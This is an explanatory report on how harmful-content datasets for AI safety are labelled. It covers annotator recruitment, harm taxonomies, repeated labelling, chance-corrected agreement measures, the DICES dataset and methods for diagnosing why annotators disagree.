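# Annotator diversity and repeated labelling in AI safety training data

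## How harmful-content datasets are labelled

Harmful-content datasets are collections of text or images that people have marked as harmful or harmless, usually under a written policy that defines harm. Companies and universities use them to teach AI models what to flag or refuse, and to test whether the models have learned it. Each example, called an item, may be a prompt, a model's reply, a whole conversation or an image. The people who judge items, called annotators, are drawn from an annotator pool, which may be a dozen trained staff at a contractor or anyone on a crowdwork website who passes a test.

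*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) lists three uses for the finished labels: training data, reward signals and evaluation. Much of the training data is used to train safety classifiers, which are separate models that flag harmful prompts or replies. For a reward signal, developers train a model on the labels to score replies, then adjust the assistant until its replies score better. They can also fine-tune an assistant directly, by continuing its training on replies that annotators judged safe. One dataset can serve most of these purposes. For *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected labelled question-and-answer pairs and trained a classifier on them. They also trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, and used both scores to fine-tune a small assistant called Alpaca-7B.

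One wrong label in a training set of 80,000 items has little effect on a model, but one in a test set of under 2,000 shifts the score of every model tested on it. Some dataset builders therefore prioritise the test set for human labelling.

### From raw text to a trained classifier

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes nearly every step of building OpenAI's 2022 moderation system, which makes the system a good example to study.

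Labelling starts with choosing which text to label. OpenAI wanted a classifier for the text its customers sent, most of which was harmless. The team drew a large random batch of customer traffic, masked personal details and ran the current version of the classifier over it. The team then sent annotators some items chosen at random, some that the classifier scored as probably harmful, and some that scored near 0.5, where its predictions were least certain. This mixture raised the share of items with at least one harm label from 3.4% to about 40%. The team struggled to find public data on self-harm and graphic violence, so it generated the first examples with GPT-3.

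How prompts are selected also determines how hard they are to label. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) built the AIMS dataset only from prompts that a set of trial classifiers gave a probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. About 70% of those prompts were adversarial, meaning they were worded to disguise the request and get past a filter. Agreement figures from such a dataset apply to borderline prompts, not to ordinary traffic.

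The policy comes next and includes a taxonomy of harms. OpenAI's taxonomy had five top-level categories. Three of them had subcategories, which mostly marked severity. Some subcategories covered text that touches on a sensitive subject without breaking the policy.

| Top-level category | Subcategories that break the policy | Subcategories that do not | Outputs the classifier learned |
|---|---|---|---|
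| Sexual content | S3: involves minors; S2: acts that could be illegal in real life; S1: other erotic content | S0: non-erotic or contextual, such as sex education | S, S3 |
| Hateful content | H2: threats or calls for violence; H1: derogatory stereotypes or support for hateful statements | H0.a: neutral mention of a group; H0.b: hate speech quoted for comment | H, H2 |
| Violence | V2: extremely graphic; V1: threats or support for violence | V0: neutral depiction in context | V, V2 |
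| Self-harm | none | none | SH |
| Harassment | none | none | HR |

The last column gives eight outputs in total, one for each of the five categories and one for the most severe subcategory in three of them. The taxonomy is therefore more detailed than the classifier's outputs. For example, it separates S1 from S2, but the classifier has no output for either. The outputs also overlap by design, so a threat against an ethnic group counts under both H and H2.

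OpenAI's instructions were prescriptive, meaning that annotators had to apply the written policy whatever their own view. Markov and colleagues argue that vague wording makes annotators rely on their own judgement, and that the resulting inconsistent labels confuse the model. Under descriptive instructions, annotators give their own opinion. Many projects fall between the two. For the *WildGuard* test set (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), for example, annotators worked from four headings of harm but could use their best judgement on anything else that was harmful by common sense.

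Annotators usually have to pass a test to be recruited. For BeaverTails, a contractor assessed roughly 200 candidates and kept 70, each of whom had matched the researchers' answers on at least 90% of a trial set. Rao and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website where people take paid studies, and required an approval rate of at least 99%, at least 200 earlier submissions and 80% agreement with the researchers on a screening task. These tests favour people who already see harm as the researchers do, which makes the labels more consistent but narrows the range of views before labelling begins. Training then continues during labelling. OpenAI held regular calibration sessions on borderline items and on cases where its auditors and the outside annotators disagreed, and rewrote the instructions afterwards.

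The labelling form affects the labels, partly because it sets what the annotator judges. Suppose a user asks how to build a bomb and the model declines. Under the BeaverTails rules, the question and answer are safe as a pair because the answer removes the risk in the question. NVIDIA's first safety dataset, described in *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024), has one judgement for the entire conversation, so the same exchange can count as unsafe because of the request. The WildGuard form avoids this problem with separate questions: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is a refusal, and whether the reply is harmful. Oesterling and colleagues point out that annotators may judge the whole exchange even when instructed to judge only the reply.

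In the first two weeks of labelling BeaverTails, annotators judged the safety of replies and ranked them in a single pass. They and the researchers disagreed so often about what made a reply harmless that a large part of the ranking data was unusable. The team then split the work into two stages. Annotators first answered yes or no for each of 14 harm categories, and then ranked the replies. Agreement in quality checks rose by about 15%.

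Forms also differ in how they let annotators express doubt. The first Aegis dataset has a "Needs Caution" option with 3,461 entries, more than any single harm category. Ghosh and colleagues trained one classifier that treats those entries as unsafe and another that treats them as safe. AIMS annotators used a four-point scale from completely safe to completely harmful, and the researchers later merged the four points into two.

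In repeated labelling, different people judge the same item. A project with N items and K people judging each one pays for N × K judgements. Most projects merge the K answers by majority vote into a gold label, the single answer that counts as correct. Others keep soft labels, which record the split, such as 67% unsafe and 33% safe, or annotator-level labels, which preserve each person's answer.

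Auditors check the labels as they arrive. BeaverTails sampled at least 10% of every batch and required 90% agreement, and every batch failed in the first two weeks. OpenAI's auditors sampled each category separately because a random sample would have been almost entirely harmless text. Many projects also include questions with known answers to catch careless annotators.

For the last step, training, OpenAI took a pretrained language model and replaced its final layer with eight small networks, one for each output in the table above. Each network returns its own score, so the classifier can flag one text for both hate and violence. The new classifier then scores the next batch of customer traffic, so a mistake it learned from annotators' labels can influence which items they see next.

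### Two meanings of "multiple labels per sample"

An item in a harmful-content dataset can have several labels because several annotators judged it, or because it belongs to several categories of harm. For example, three people might judge this invented message to a classmate against four categories: "Go back to your own country. If I see you on Monday, you'll regret it."

| | Hate | Violence | Harassment | Self-harm |
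|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Annotator 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Annotator 3 | no | yes | no | no |
| Majority vote | no | yes | yes | no |
| Soft label (share of yes) | 33% | 100% | 67% | 0% |

The grid shows the labels for one item, with a row for each annotator and a column for each kind of harm. A column shows repeated labelling, in which several annotators (here K = 3) answer the same question. A row shows multi-category labelling, which machine-learning papers normally call "multi-label". Annotator 1, for example, marked the item with three kinds of harm. Collecting labels from more annotators adds rows, a finer taxonomy adds columns, and neither can replace the other.

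If a labelling form allows only one category, three annotators might pick hate, harassment and violence for the same message. All three think the message is unsafe, yet no category wins a majority. Published examples can also be unclear about whether one annotator ticked several categories or several annotators ticked one each. Ghosh and colleagues, for example, print a question about posting a bomb to a friend with two categories beside it, illegal weapons and criminal planning, and the example doesn't show which of these happened.

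### How several datasets compare

Two more datasets belong in the comparison. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) enlarged NVIDIA's first collection and added AI annotators (models that do an annotator's job). *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tested image-and-text prompts from six Asian countries and territories, with local annotators judging safety and cultural appropriateness as separate questions. A dash in the table means that the paper's main account of its labelling does not give that information.

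| Dataset | Labels per item | Annotators | Harm categories | Several categories per item? | Merging | Annotator-level labels released? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues | 1 in the 30k version; 3.34 on average in the 330k version | About 70 full-time contract staff | 14 | Yes | Safe only if clear of all 14; repeated labels counted as separate entries | Apparently, as separate entries |
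| Aegis 1.0, Ghosh and colleagues | At least 3 | 12 annotators, 2 quality checkers | 13, plus 9 finer | Yes | – | – |
| WildGuardMix, Rao and colleagues | Test set: 3. Training set: mostly AI labels | Prolific workers; GPT-4 | 13, fixed when the prompts were generated | No; annotators mark none | Majority vote; items without two matching answers dropped | – |
| Aegis 2.0, Ghosh and colleagues | At least 3 | 12 annotators; 3 AI annotators for replies | 12, plus 9 finer | Yes | Majority vote on safe or unsafe; AI annotators' categories pooled | – |
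| AIMS, Ferrao and colleagues | 1 for most prompts; more for 225 | Human annotators | None; safe or harmful only | No | Repeated labels kept as separate entries | Apparently, as separate entries |
| Pluralis v0.1, Parrish and colleagues | 3 | Bilingual locals: vendor staff, volunteers and some co-authors | Separate lists for safety and for cultural breaches | Yes, for cultural breaches | Majority vote; a reviewer reconciles severity | Kept in the dataset; public release still to come |

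Three people usually label each item, presumably because their votes on a yes-or-no question cannot tie. But the majority vote then produces the same gold label whether they split 2–1 or all agree.

A dataset's headline size can count labels rather than unique items. BeaverTails is listed as having 333,963 labelled pairs, but only 99,734 of them are unique. AIMS has 1,724 labels on 1,275 prompts. Only 225 of those prompts went to more than one person, so the other 1,050 have one label each.

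The Aegis 2.0 paper reports 86,736 labels, the same number as the first Aegis paper, although the dataset has grown from 26,541 items to 34,248. This averages about 2.5 labels per item, so some items must have fewer than the stated minimum of three. A model wrote 5,200 of the items as artificial refusals, which may explain most of the shortfall.

The category counts are not comparable either. Aegis 1.0 and 2.0 list the same main categories, and the count drops from 13 to 12 only because it leaves out "Other". In Aegis 2.0, annotators who chose "Other" could describe the harm in their own words, and the team later sorted those descriptions into the nine finer categories. For WildGuardMix, by contrast, the researchers gave GPT-4 a subcategory and asked for prompts to fit it, so the label records what the prompt was meant to be about. The test-set annotators judged only harm and refusal, so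 their answers cannot confirm the subcategory.

### From human labels to mixed labelling

People supplied the safety labels for BeaverTails in 2023. A year later, GPT-4 supplied most of the labels for the WildGuardMix training set, and people checked a sample of 500 items. Their majority vote on harmfulness matched GPT-4's label for 92% of prompts and 82% of replies. In Aegis 2.0, people vote on whether a conversation is safe. If they find it unsafe, three AI annotators decide whether the reply itself was harmful. NVIDIA chose those annotators and the wording of their instructions based on how closely their answers matched those of the WildGuard classifier, which was trained on WildGuardMix, so some of GPT-4's judgement has probably passed into Aegis 2.0. In Pluralis, people label a sample, AI annotators grade the rest, and human experts review the items on which the models disagree.

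AIMS is a harder test of the WildGuardMix labels because it uses borderline prompts from that dataset. The new human labels matched the original ones only 72% of the time, and the mismatches were concentrated among adversarial prompts. Some of the drop from 92% must come from the choice of hard prompts, on which the AIMS annotators also disagreed with one another.

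## Measuring disagreement between annotators

Inter-annotator agreement measures how often annotators give the same answer about the same item. Dataset builders use it to test whether their instructions are clear, and sometimes to decide how many labels to collect. For *SalamahBench*, a set of harmful prompts in Arabic, Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) asked two safety experts to judge the same sample of 500 prompts. The experts agreed on whether a prompt was harmful 94.4% of the time. After seeing this and similar results, the team had only one person label each of the other 10,254 prompts. But 94.4% is hard to interpret on its own, because percentage agreement also depends on how many of the items are harmful.

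### Correcting for chance

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two annotators gave the same answer. It works badly when harmful items are rare. Suppose two annotators each flag 20 of 1,000 items as harmful, but only 10 items are flagged by both. Their percentage agreement is 98%, even though each flagged only half of the items the other did.

| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
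|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A does not flag | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The annotators agree on 980 items, or 98%, but neither of them flagged 970 of those. They agree on 10 of the 30 items that at least one of them flagged. If annotator B had marked every item harmless without reading it, agreement with A would still be 98%.

Chance-corrected coefficients compare the observed agreement, Pₒ, with a baseline, Pₑ. The baseline is the agreement that annotators would reach if they gave out labels at their usual rates without looking at the items:

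coefficient = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than the baseline, and a negative score means worse than the baseline.

Cohen's kappa (κ) compares two annotators and estimates chance agreement (Pₑ) from how often each one flags items. In the example, both flag 2%. By chance, both would flag 0.02 × 0.02 of the items and both would pass 0.98 × 0.98 of them, so Pₑ is 0.9608. Kappa is then (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.49, which is roughly halfway from chance to perfect agreement. If B instead marked everything harmless, kappa would be 0.

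Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more annotators. The observed agreement on an item is the share of annotator pairs that agree, so a 2–1 split among three people counts as one third and a unanimous vote counts as 1. The baseline comes from each label's share of all the labels given by all annotators. Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of labels for every item, as James (2026) explains in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these measures.

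Krippendorff's alpha (α) does not have that restriction. It equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. It also works for graded scales, where a near miss can count as a smaller disagreement than a complete reversal. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) shows that alpha uses the pooled baseline of Fleiss' kappa, with a small correction for sample size. James's description of alpha as equivalent to Cohen's kappa when two annotators label everything is therefore slightly inaccurate, but the difference matters only when the annotators flag at quite different rates. In the example above, all three coefficients round to 0.49.

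### What kappa leaves out

Very different patterns of disagreement can produce the same kappa. In the original example, each annotator passed half of the items that the other flagged. Suppose instead that annotator A flags 30 of the 1,000 items and annotator B flags 10, all of which A also flagged. Agreement is still 98% and kappa is still 0.49, but now the annotators may see the items in much the same way and use different thresholds for flagging them, which a clearer policy might fix.

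Real data can look like the second pattern. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reports 92.57% agreement and a kappa of 0.664 between two annotators. The first flagged 161 prompt-and-reply pairs and the second flagged 103. These figures fit a sample of 1,050 pairs in which only the first annotator flagged 68 pairs and only the second flagged 10. Most of the disagreement therefore ran in one direction, which can't be seen from the kappa.

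Kappa is also unstable when nearly all items belong to one class. For SalamahBench, two annotators labelled the variety of Arabic in each of 1,440 model replies and agreed on 98.12% of them. Kappa was only 0.419, because the great majority of replies were in Modern Standard Arabic. The score depends heavily on the few replies in other varieties, so its confidence interval is wide, from 0.231 to 0.590.

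*Code as a Weapon* reports a more extreme case. For its 2026 dataset, five AI annotators labelled each prompt as a request for code or for knowledge. In one group, the consensus label was "code" for all 320 prompts, and average agreement was 98.9%. The agreement expected by chance was therefore close to 1. Kappa divides by one minus that value, so it was uninformative here. The paper recommends plain percentage agreement for such groups.

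Other papers use Gwet's AC1 or PABAK (prevalence-adjusted, bias-adjusted kappa) instead. Both use the formula above with a different baseline. If annotators flag a share p of the items, Fleiss' baseline is p² + (1 − p)², the AC1 baseline is 2p(1 − p), and the PABAK baseline is always 0.5. In the original example, AC1 is 0.98 and PABAK is 0.96, but two annotators who each flagged 20 items at random would still typically score about 0.96 and 0.92. In Menzner and Leidner's simulations, annotators who ticked 20% of the boxes at random averaged 0.53 on AC1 and 0.36 on PABAK, while the Fleiss-type coefficient stayed near 0. A high AC1 on rare harm is therefore weak evidence that annotators can recognise the harm.

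A simple remedy is to report agreement on flagged items separately. In the original example, this "positive agreement" is 50%, because each annotator flagged half of the items the other flagged, while agreement on harmless items is 99%.

Multi-category labelling makes raw agreement look better still, because every box that two annotators both leave empty can count as a match. Menzner and Leidner illustrate this with three annotators who marked four news sentences for 31 kinds of bias. Raw agreement was 91%, but it fell to 76% when the 20 kinds that no annotator used were excluded. The Fleiss-type coefficient was 0.23 both times, because unused categories have no weight in it.

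Rare categories also have little weight in the overall score. A category that annotators tick 30% of the time counts for nearly eleven times as much as one they tick 2% of the time. The overall score for a harm taxonomy can therefore be good even when annotators agree poorly on the rarest harms.

### The DICES dataset

Three labels per item are too few to show how a whole annotator pool would have voted. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) provides enough labels to show this. DICES stands for Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety, and most of the team worked at Google. The dataset's two parts come from a collection of about 8,000 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Each conversation has at most five turns, and the safety questions are about the chatbot's last reply.

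| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
| Annotators | 173 | 123 |
| Countries | India (93 annotators) and the US (80) | US |
| Labels per conversation | 60–70 | 123, or 104 after quality checks |
| Division of work | Each annotator judged some of the conversations | Every annotator judged all of them |
| Safety questions | 24 | 16 |
| Annotators flagged as unreliable | 13 | 19 |
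| Expert safety labels | None | All conversations |
| Expert ratings of topic and severity | 400 conversations (480 in Aroyo and colleagues' slides) | All conversations |

Annotators first said whether they could understand the conversation. In DICES-350 they then answered "yes" (unsafe), "no" or "unsure" to questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of policy, such as promoting a brand. Unreliable annotators included those who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label.

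To get one overall answer from each person, the researchers counted a conversation as unsafe if the annotator answered "yes" to any safety question. If the annotator never answered "yes" but answered "unsure" at least once, the overall answer was "unsure". Under this rule, two annotators count as agreeing that a reply is unsafe even if one objected to bias and the other to misinformation. A longer list of questions also gives each person more chances to say "yes". After the quality checks, DICES-350 had 36,400 overall answers, of which just over 60% were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

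One in-house specialist produced the expert safety labels in DICES-350, and a pool of five others verified them. The expert labels differed from the crowd's majority vote on 34% of the conversations. The expert label was unsafe and the crowd's was safe in 30%, and the reverse was true in 4%. An agreement coefficient computed from the crowd's labels alone could not have revealed this gap. James points out that agreement shows annotators are consistent, but they can consistently measure something other than what the researchers intended.

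*The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, an earlier Google study by Aroyo, Díaz and colleagues, examined safety votes on 990 conversations, each labelled by 40 annotators. For about a quarter of the conversations, the safe and unsafe votes were nearly balanced, with 15 to 25 on each side. The share would probably be lower in ordinary use, because people had set out to cause trouble in the conversations studied.

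The study had two rounds, four months apart, with 96 annotators in each and 19 people who took part in both. That makes 173 different people, the same number as in DICES-990, so the labels are probably the same. Eleven of the 19 returning annotators contradicted their own earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times across the 25 questions about each conversation. Some of the disagreement between annotators therefore comes from individuals answering inconsistently.

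### What three or five labels conceal

Suppose 40% of the annotator pool would call an item unsafe. If a project draws three annotators at random, the majority says "unsafe" when two or three of them do:

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352

The gold label differs from the pool's majority about 35% of the time. With five annotators, this falls only to about 32%. The table below gives this rate for other items, along with the chance that three annotators all agree.

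| Share of pool who would say "unsafe" | One label says "unsafe" | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 | All 3 annotators agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 3% | 1% | under 0.1% | 73% |
| 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% | under 0.1% | 52% |
| 30% | 30% | 22% | 16% | 2% | 37% |
| 40% | 40% | 35% | 32% | 15% | 28% |

Three labels per item work fairly well when nine people in ten would agree, but badly on contested items, which are often the ones a policy team most needs to know about. Even 25 labels give the wrong majority 15% of the time when the annotator pool splits 60–40.

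A unanimous vote among three annotators is limited evidence that the wider pool agrees. Three annotators chosen at random will all agree 28% of the time on an item that splits the pool 60–40, and 25% of the time on one that splits it evenly. A project that collected three labels per conversation would therefore have seen no disagreement on roughly a quarter, or slightly more, of the nearly balanced conversations in the Google study.

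### Agreement figures from safety datasets

Published agreement figures come from very different tasks. For *KSAFE-MM* (2026), a Korean safety test set that combines text and images, five native Korean experts decided whether to keep or discard 100 generated items. For *GuardTrace-VL* (2025), three AI safety experts sorted items into harmful, potentially harmful and safe. For *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students classified 50 unsafe trajectories, which are records of the steps an AI agent took. The *ATBench* score is the share of the students' answers that matched the benchmark's final labels, so it does not measure agreement between the students.

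| Dataset | What annotators judged | Annotators and items | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard test set | Is the prompt harmful? | 3 per item | Fleiss' κ 0.55 |
| | Is the reply a refusal? | 3 per item | Fleiss' κ 0.72 |
| | Is the reply harmful? | 3 per item | Fleiss' κ 0.50 |
| Aegis 2.0, Ghosh and colleagues | Is the conversation safe, and which harms does it contain? | At least 3 per item, from a team of 12 | About 74% |
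| *GuardTrace-VL* | Harmful, potentially harmful or safe? | 3 experts; items with conflicting first votes | Fleiss' κ 0.74 |
| AIMS, Ferrao and colleagues | Is the prompt harmful? | 6 students; 225 borderline prompts | Cohen's κ 0.55 |
| SalamahBench, Abdelnasser and colleagues | Is the prompt harmful? | 2 experts; 500 prompts | 94.4%; Cohen's κ 0.820 |
| | Is the reply safe? | 2 people; 1,440 replies | 85.83%; Cohen's κ 0.714 |
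| | Is the reply a refusal? | 2 people; 1,440 replies | 90.83%; Cohen's κ 0.669 |
| *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* | Is the prompt-and-reply pair harmful? | 2 people | 92.57%; Cohen's κ 0.664 |
| *KSAFE-MM* | Keep or discard the item? | 5 experts; 100 items | AC1 0.91 |
| *ATBench* | How did the agent fail? | 3 students; 50 trajectories | 60–72% match with final labels |

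The scores in the last column depend partly on the question asked and the coefficient used, so they are not a reliable way to rank these datasets by quality. When Abdelnasser and colleagues counted three possible answers about the safety of a reply instead of two, kappa fell from 0.714 to 0.598 for the same annotators and replies. Their annotators agreed more often about refusals than about safety, but kappa was lower for refusals. AC1 was higher for refusals, at 0.873 compared with 0.721 for safety.

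The base rate, meaning the share of items that are harmful, can matter even more. Menzner and Leidner give a formula for two annotators who each misjudge a fixed share of items at random. If that share is 10%, the annotators agree on 82% of items whatever the base rate, but kappa changes with it. Under this formula, the rise from 3.4% to about 40% harmful items in OpenAI's moderation data would lift kappa from 0.19 to 0.63 even if the annotators did not improve. Real mistakes are not this evenly spread, so these numbers are only illustrative.

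The same problem arises within a single dataset. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* reports 1,535 harmful pairs out of 41,944, or 3.7%. Its kappa of 0.664 comes from a sample in which the two human annotators flagged roughly 15% and 10% of pairs as harmful. Their kappa on the full collection would probably be lower, because harmful pairs are rarer there.

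Training and the choice of items differ too. The GuardTrace-VL experts each had at least two years of AI safety experience, and they discussed 50 practice items until they reached consensus on every ambiguous case. The AIMS annotators were students who practised on 30 prompts before labelling the dataset's borderline prompts. A kappa of 0.55 on those borderline prompts may reflect more careful work than a higher kappa on easy ones.

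Authors often describe their scores with words such as "moderate" or "substantial", following a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. James notes that not all researchers accept its thresholds. The words also hide the differences described above. The GuardTrace-VL paper calls a Fleiss' kappa of 0.74 "substantial", and the KSAFE-MM paper uses the same word for an AC1 of 0.91.

### Measuring how the votes split

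These coefficients describe a whole dataset, so researchers need a measure for each item to find the contested ones. The simplest is plurality size, the share of annotators who chose the most popular answer. Another is entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of votes for answer i. Entropy is 0 when everyone agrees and rises as the votes spread more evenly over the possible answers. An even split between two answers gives 1 bit, and a 90–10 split gives 0.47 bits.

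Entropy ignores the order of the answer options, which is a drawback on a graded scale. It is the same for an even split between "harmless" and "probably harmless" as for an even split between "harmless" and "very harmful". Variance, the usual statistical measure of spread, accounts for the distance between answers, but one unusual vote can make it large.

Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, propose the Opposition Index to pick out items on which annotators form two opposed camps. It divides the scale into low, middle and high ratings and uses the share of annotators in each part:

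Opposition Index = 2 × min(P_low, P_high) × (1 − P_mid)

The index is 1 when half the annotators give low ratings and the other half give high ratings. It is 0 when there are no low ratings or no high ratings. The invented ratings below use a scale from 0 (harmless) to 4 (very harmful), with 0 and 1 counted as low and 3 and 4 as high.

| Ratings from six annotators | Pattern | Entropy | Variance | Opposition Index |
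|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | Mild spread | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 | Wide spread | 2.25 | 2.00 | 0.44 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 4 | One outlier | 0.65 | 2.67 | 0.33 |
| 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3 | Two camps | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.00 |

Entropy is the same for the item with a mild spread and the item with two camps, and variance is highest for the item with one outlier. Only the Opposition Index is highest for the item with two camps. One of Zhang and Çöltekin's real examples is a tweet joking that Donald Trump would love April Fools' Day because fake news is acceptable then. Three annotators rated it not offensive, three rated it offensive, and nobody chose the middle option, so its index is 1.

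Statistical tests for distributions with two peaks are unreliable with only about five ratings per item. The Opposition Index can be computed from five ratings, but it is sensitive to noise. If four people choose the lowest rating and a fifth clicks the highest by mistake, the index is 0.4. Yes-or-no labels have no middle option, so the index is twice the minority's share of the vote and adds no new information.

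Graded ratings can also show that a disagreement is smaller than a yes-or-no label suggests. On the four-point AIMS scale, Ferrao and colleagues found that most disagreements were between neighbouring points. The two middle points are "uncertain safe" and "uncertain harmful", so when the researchers merged the scale into two labels, a one-step difference between them counted as complete disagreement. If about half of the answers were "harmful", a kappa of 0.55 means that roughly a fifth of the pairs contained one "safe" and one "harmful" answer.

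Zhang and Çöltekin also tried to predict disagreement from the text alone, using datasets of offensive, hateful and toxic language. Their models' estimates of variance correlated with the real values at about 0.3 to 0.45. The models did worse on the most divided items, predicting an Opposition Index of around 0.4 where the true value was close to 1. The researchers suggest that such items were too rare to learn from, that some extreme values were noise, and that part of the division came from the annotators' views and experience, which a model cannot infer from the text.

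## Why annotators disagree about harm

Annotators may disagree about an item because one of them made a mistake, because the policy wording has more than one plausible reading, or because they have different values. Agreement coefficients cannot separate these causes. Oesterling and colleagues divided the causes this way and built a method that uses only the labels to tell them apart.

### Three causes and their remedies

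| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake in carrying out the task | The annotator should judge only the model's reply, but marks a polite refusal as unsafe because the user's request was abusive | Better training and quality checks |
| Unclear policy wording | The policy bans "offensive language" and does not mention quoting it for teaching | Rewrite the policy |
| Different values | Two annotators read a frank answer about sex in the same way, but only one of them thinks it is harmful | Deliberate about whose views the labels should reflect |

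The wrong remedy for disagreement can do damage. Retraining does not help annotators who applied a vague rule in good faith, and a majority vote on a question of values discards the minority view. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They note that managers often treat all low-agreement labels as errors, reject the work and refuse to pay for it. If the instructions were unclear, any replacement annotators will disagree too.

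Harvey and colleagues also separate unclear instructions from items that lack the information needed for a decision, such as a joke that refers to a deleted message. Rewriting the policy cannot fix those items, so the project team has to restore the missing context or drop them.

Annotators who lack relevant knowledge can also appear to be making mistakes. In *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2023) compared the DICES crowd with the trust and safety experts who set the gold labels. The two groups cited breaches of company policy at similar rates, but for different conversations. The correlation between their answers was 0.39 for policy breaches and 0.70 for political affiliation. In one conversation, a user and the chatbot chatted happily about Fourth of July fireworks. The experts called it unsafe because it discussed regulated goods, but that rule is hard to guess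 from the conversation. The study treats such gaps as differences in expertise.

Giving the same person the same item again later can reveal careless mistakes. A changed answer suggests inattention or uncertainty, as with the returning annotators in the Google study who contradicted themselves. A repeated answer is harder to interpret, because someone who misunderstood the task will probably misunderstand it again. Few projects run this check. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56 papers that report it, out of more than 80,000 in the main computational linguistics archive.

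There is little direct evidence on how common each cause is. For *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), a dataset of Reddit comments, three expert annotators reviewed 47 English comments and classified their own disagreements about what each comment implied, such as who its target was. Depending on the question, mistakes alone explained the disagreement on 2–21% of the comments, and differences in perspective alone on up to 19%. On up to 34%, the annotators had given different answers that were all correct. For example, one comment about the earthquake in Turkey mentioned both harm to Muslim Turks and bad conduct by President Erdoğan, and the annotators had picked different ones. These figures exclude disagreements over whether a comment was toxic, because the researchers chose comments on which the annotators agreed about toxicity. People reviewing their own answers may also be inclined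 to find them defensible.

Unclear wording and different values are the hardest causes of disagreement to tell apart. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a policy that tells a model to encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". The wording is vague, but any clearer version would have to favour somebody's idea of equality. Harvey and colleagues recommend better instructions and better-defined categories for both causes, whereas Oesterling and colleagues want developers to deliberate about differences in values before writing anything down. The distinction matters a great deal if the labels are supposed to represent what people think, but hardly at all if a developer only needs consistent labels, since clearer instructions can produce those in either case.

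### Annotator Policy Models

Researchers could ask annotators to explain every label, but this is expensive, and people's stated reasons often don't match how they actually decided. An Annotator Policy Model instead infers a person's rules from labels that a project has already collected. Oesterling and colleagues build one in four steps:

1. **List the concepts.** GPT-4o goes through a safety dataset and lists the words and phrases relevant to safety. The researchers remove near-duplicates and group related terms, so that "bullets" and "gunpowder" become "ammunition". For BeaverTails this left 483 concepts.
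2. **Mark the concepts in each item.** An embedding model, which converts text into numbers that represent its meaning, finds the concepts closest to each item. An item has about ten on average.
3. **Fit a simple model for each annotator.** The model predicts the annotator's labels from the concepts. It treats every item as safe unless some concept counts as evidence of harm. One version gives each concept a weight and adds the weights up. The other consists of readable rules.
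4. **Compare the models.** All of them use the same list of concepts, so researchers can pick out the rules that one annotator's model has and another's lacks.

The rule model for GPT-4o as an annotator on BeaverTails predicts "unsafe" if the text matches any one of its rules. One rule is that the text involves weaponry. Another is that it involves both "substances" and "drug consumption methods".

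The researchers validated the method on five AI annotators. The models correctly predicted the annotators' labels on 71–83% of items they had not seen. The paper's headline figure of over 80% holds for only three of the five annotators, and only on BeaverTails, where the test covered just the drugs and weapons category. The rule version also has a weakness that the accuracy figures don't show. On WildGuardMix, it caught only 48–62% of the items that the AI annotators had called unsafe, so its rules describe only part of what those annotators objected to.

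Two further tests checked whether the rules reflected how annotators label. In the first, the researchers used GPT-4o as two separate annotators, telling one to treat weapons as safe and the other to treat drugs as safe. The comparison correctly recovered the difference. In the second, GPT-4o edited unsafe items to remove the concepts that a policy model relied on, and the researchers checked whether the annotator's label changed as predicted. The predictions matched the new labels in most cases, although some edits only added a note that the text was fictional.

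#### Findings on human annotators

Oesterling and colleagues then turned to the 350 DICES conversations that 123 people had judged. They made a new list of concepts, which included descriptions of behaviour such as "model: asks a follow-up question", and used a small AI model to mark them. They fitted a rule model to each person's labels and compared it with one fitted to the expert gold labels. Three patterns stood out:

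- Some annotators marked a conversation as unsafe when the user behaved harmfully, even if the chatbot replied safely. The researchers count this as a mistake.
- Others marked a reply as unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. They saw this as accepting what the user had said.
- Others objected when the chatbot asked friendly follow-up questions about a harmful topic, which could encourage the user to continue.

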